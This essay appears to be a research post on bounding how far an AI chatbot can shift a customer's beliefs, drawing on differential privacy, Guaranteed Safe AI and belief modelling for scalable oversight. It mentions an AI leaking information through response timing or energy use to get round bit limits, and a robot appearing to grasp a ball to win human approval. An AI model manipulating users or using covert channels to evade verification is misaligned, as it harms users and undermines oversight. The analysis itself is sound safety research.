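|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25% | 3.9% |
| 30% | 9.7% | 63% |
| 50% | 20% | 80% |
| 90% | 69% | 97% |

If the customer who started at 30% is a Bayesian who understands the chatbot, she can't get past 63%, so a move to 75% would show that she either isn't a Bayesian or doesn't understand the chatbot.

The limit also covers claims the verifier hasn't thought of. The probability of a message if the battery pays off is an average of its probabilities in all the detailed states where that happens, such as one with high electricity prices and a sunny roof. The same is true if the battery doesn't pay off. If the message's probabilities in any two detailed states differ by at most a factor of 4, so do the two averages, however she weights the states. The verifier therefore doesn't need the million probabilities that a complete prior over twenty claims would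 require.

The idea comes from research on privacy. Evfimievski, Gehrke and Srikant (2003) studied how people could disguise their data by adding randomness before handing it over. They found a condition that limits what anyone can learn about a person, and it can be applied without knowing how the original data are distributed. Differential privacy, developed soon afterwards, requires that changing one person's record alter the probability of any published result by at most a fixed factor. According to *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025), later work showed that the strictest form of differential privacy limits the ratio of posterior to prior odds for a strong adversary, meaning one who already knows everybody else's records.

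Weaker adversaries turned out to be harder to handle. A study showing that smoking causes cancer changes what people believe about every smoker, including those who weren't in it. Comparing an adversary's posterior with her prior can't cover arbitrary background knowledge, so *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) compares it with the posterior she would have reached without the person's data. A guarantee about influence that limited only what the chatbot revealed about the customer's own house would have the same gap, because the chatbot could change her mind by telling her about electricity prices. The limit therefore has to apply to every pair of states.

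The rest of the analogy with differential privacy is less helpful. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which applies the theory to the 2020 US census, assumes an attacker who knows everything about how the published figures were produced except the random numbers. This assumption is cautious for privacy, since a better-informed attacker learns more, but it is optimistic for influence. If a customer wrongly thinks the chatbot's messages have a likelihood ratio of 50, her belief will rise from 30% to 96%, even if the real ratio never exceeds 4. A guarantee is supposed to protect customers like her, but this one covers only those who understand the chatbot.

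### What the limit costs

The limit applies to honest evidence as much as to manipulation. Suppose the chatbot knows for certain whether the government has extended a subsidy for home batteries. If it always says the subsidy was extended when that's true and never when it's false, the likelihood ratio of that statement is infinite. To keep the ratio at 4, the developer could make the chatbot randomly give the wrong answer 20% of the time, which means programming it to mislead customers about a fact it knows.

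Several messages make this worse, because their likelihood ratios multiply. Ten independent messages that each reach the limit of 4 have a combined ratio of about a million. To keep the combined ratio of ten messages under 4, each would need a ratio of at most 1.15, and the chatbot could give the right answer only 53% of the time. Researchers in differential privacy manage the same problem with a privacy budget, which limits the total privacy loss from all the results they publish.

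This limit also applies to all influence, whether or not the evidence warrants it. A customer whose belief rises from 30% to 60% after a meaningless message has violated Bayes' rule but stayed under the limit, so the limit could at most supplement the candidate guarantee.

Limiting how much a chatbot's messages depend on the facts would do much less harm on subjects where it has no reason to inform anyone. Customers lose little if a battery seller's chatbot can't tell them anything about an election. But a developer would have to show that none of the chatbot's messages depends much on those facts, even through its choice of examples or what it leaves out. Testing can't establish this for every possible message, so the developer would have to build the limit into the system.

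### A sound over-approximation of human psychology

A sound over-approximation can be much cruder than the system it describes, because it may include things the system would never do. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives an example from biology. To show that a virus can't infect people, it may be enough to check that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating a whole body. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but every virus that passed would be safe.

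The critic who asked for a sound over-approximation of human psychology also asked how anyone could specify that an AI won't exploit human psychology. Another commenter suggested a model based on quantity of information, which assumes people are safe from any manipulative message shorter than N bits. The verifier would then prove that each use of the AI communicates at most one bit, and nobody could use it more than N times.

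The same commenter listed several problems with this. An AI could send extra information through how long it takes to answer or how much energy it uses. People might tolerate a thousand hostile bits spread over a year but not in a minute, so the verifier would need several values of N, and nobody knows any of them. Drugs and disease also affect people's minds, so the verifier would need separate proofs about the physical environment.

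Limiting the number of bits also doesn't guarantee a limit on belief change, because it restricts how many different messages there can be, but not how strongly people react to each one. One bit is enough to settle any yes-or-no question. A chatbot that answers only "yes" or "no" about the subsidy can take a customer from 30% to certainty if she trusts it.

A sound model of reactions would have to be very broad. In the experiment with photographs of faces, people who had been nearly sure of the opposite treated a recommendation with a likelihood ratio of 2.75 as if its ratio were about 18. A set that includes such people must allow the customer to go from 30% to 89% on mild advice, and some individuals will react more strongly than the average. The verifier would have to refuse a certificate to almost any chatbot that gives advice, unless he left those people out and made the model unsound.

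One critic made this point more bluntly, calling it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations could be feasible and still exclude anything worth excluding, and dismissing the programme as "vaporware". Another commenter thought that was unfair, since the original paper was less than a year old and ARIA and other funders were paying for projects that would test the ideas. That is a fair defence of the programme as a whole, but it is weaker for chatbots. The original post describes the approach as unpromising for them, on the grounds that natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally. It recommends the approach for things like electrical grids and supply chains.

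### Covering a person's beliefs

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, also look for a model broad enough to stand in for a person's unknown beliefs, but they want to use it to learn what people value from their feedback on an AI's behaviour when they may misunderstand what the AI did. In an early experiment, people watching a video praised a robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. A developer who knows that these people believed the hand had grasped the ball can infer that they value grasping, and reward the robot for actually grasping the ball.

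Lang and Forré doubt that people hold probabilities over everything an AI might have done, so their model isn't Bayesian. They describe a belief as a list of features, each with a strength:

feedback = sum over features of (believed strength × how much the person values the feature)

Suppose a woman rates sales chats and cares whether customers understand the price and whether they leave happy. If she thinks every chat she sees has both features or neither, her ratings reveal only their combined value. Showing her chats with just one feature separates the two values. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no such ambiguity remains about the behaviour possible in the AI's environment.

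Nobody has a list of the features a real person uses, so the paper requires only that a model cover the true one. This means it can represent every set of values, and every pattern of feedback, that is compatible with the person's true belief model. The paper proves that a covering model that is also complete can replace the true one for inferring what the person values. It also shows that a model covers the true one exactly when a linear map can translate the model's features into the person's and agree with the person's beliefs about what they observed.

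The two requirements conflict, much as width and usefulness do for sets of priors. Adding features makes it easier to cover the person's beliefs, but removing the ambiguity then requires more varied observations. Lang and Forré suggest adapting a large AI model for the purpose, because other researchers have found linear maps from language models' internal states to features that people can interpret. They call the proposal preliminary, and their paper is theoretical.

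Covering would help a developer avoid rewarding an AI for creating false impressions. It wouldn't bound the AI's influence, because the method takes the person's belief as given and doesn't test whether the evidence justified it. The developer also needs a reason to think the linear map exists, and whether it exists depends on the features and beliefs of a person he can't observe.
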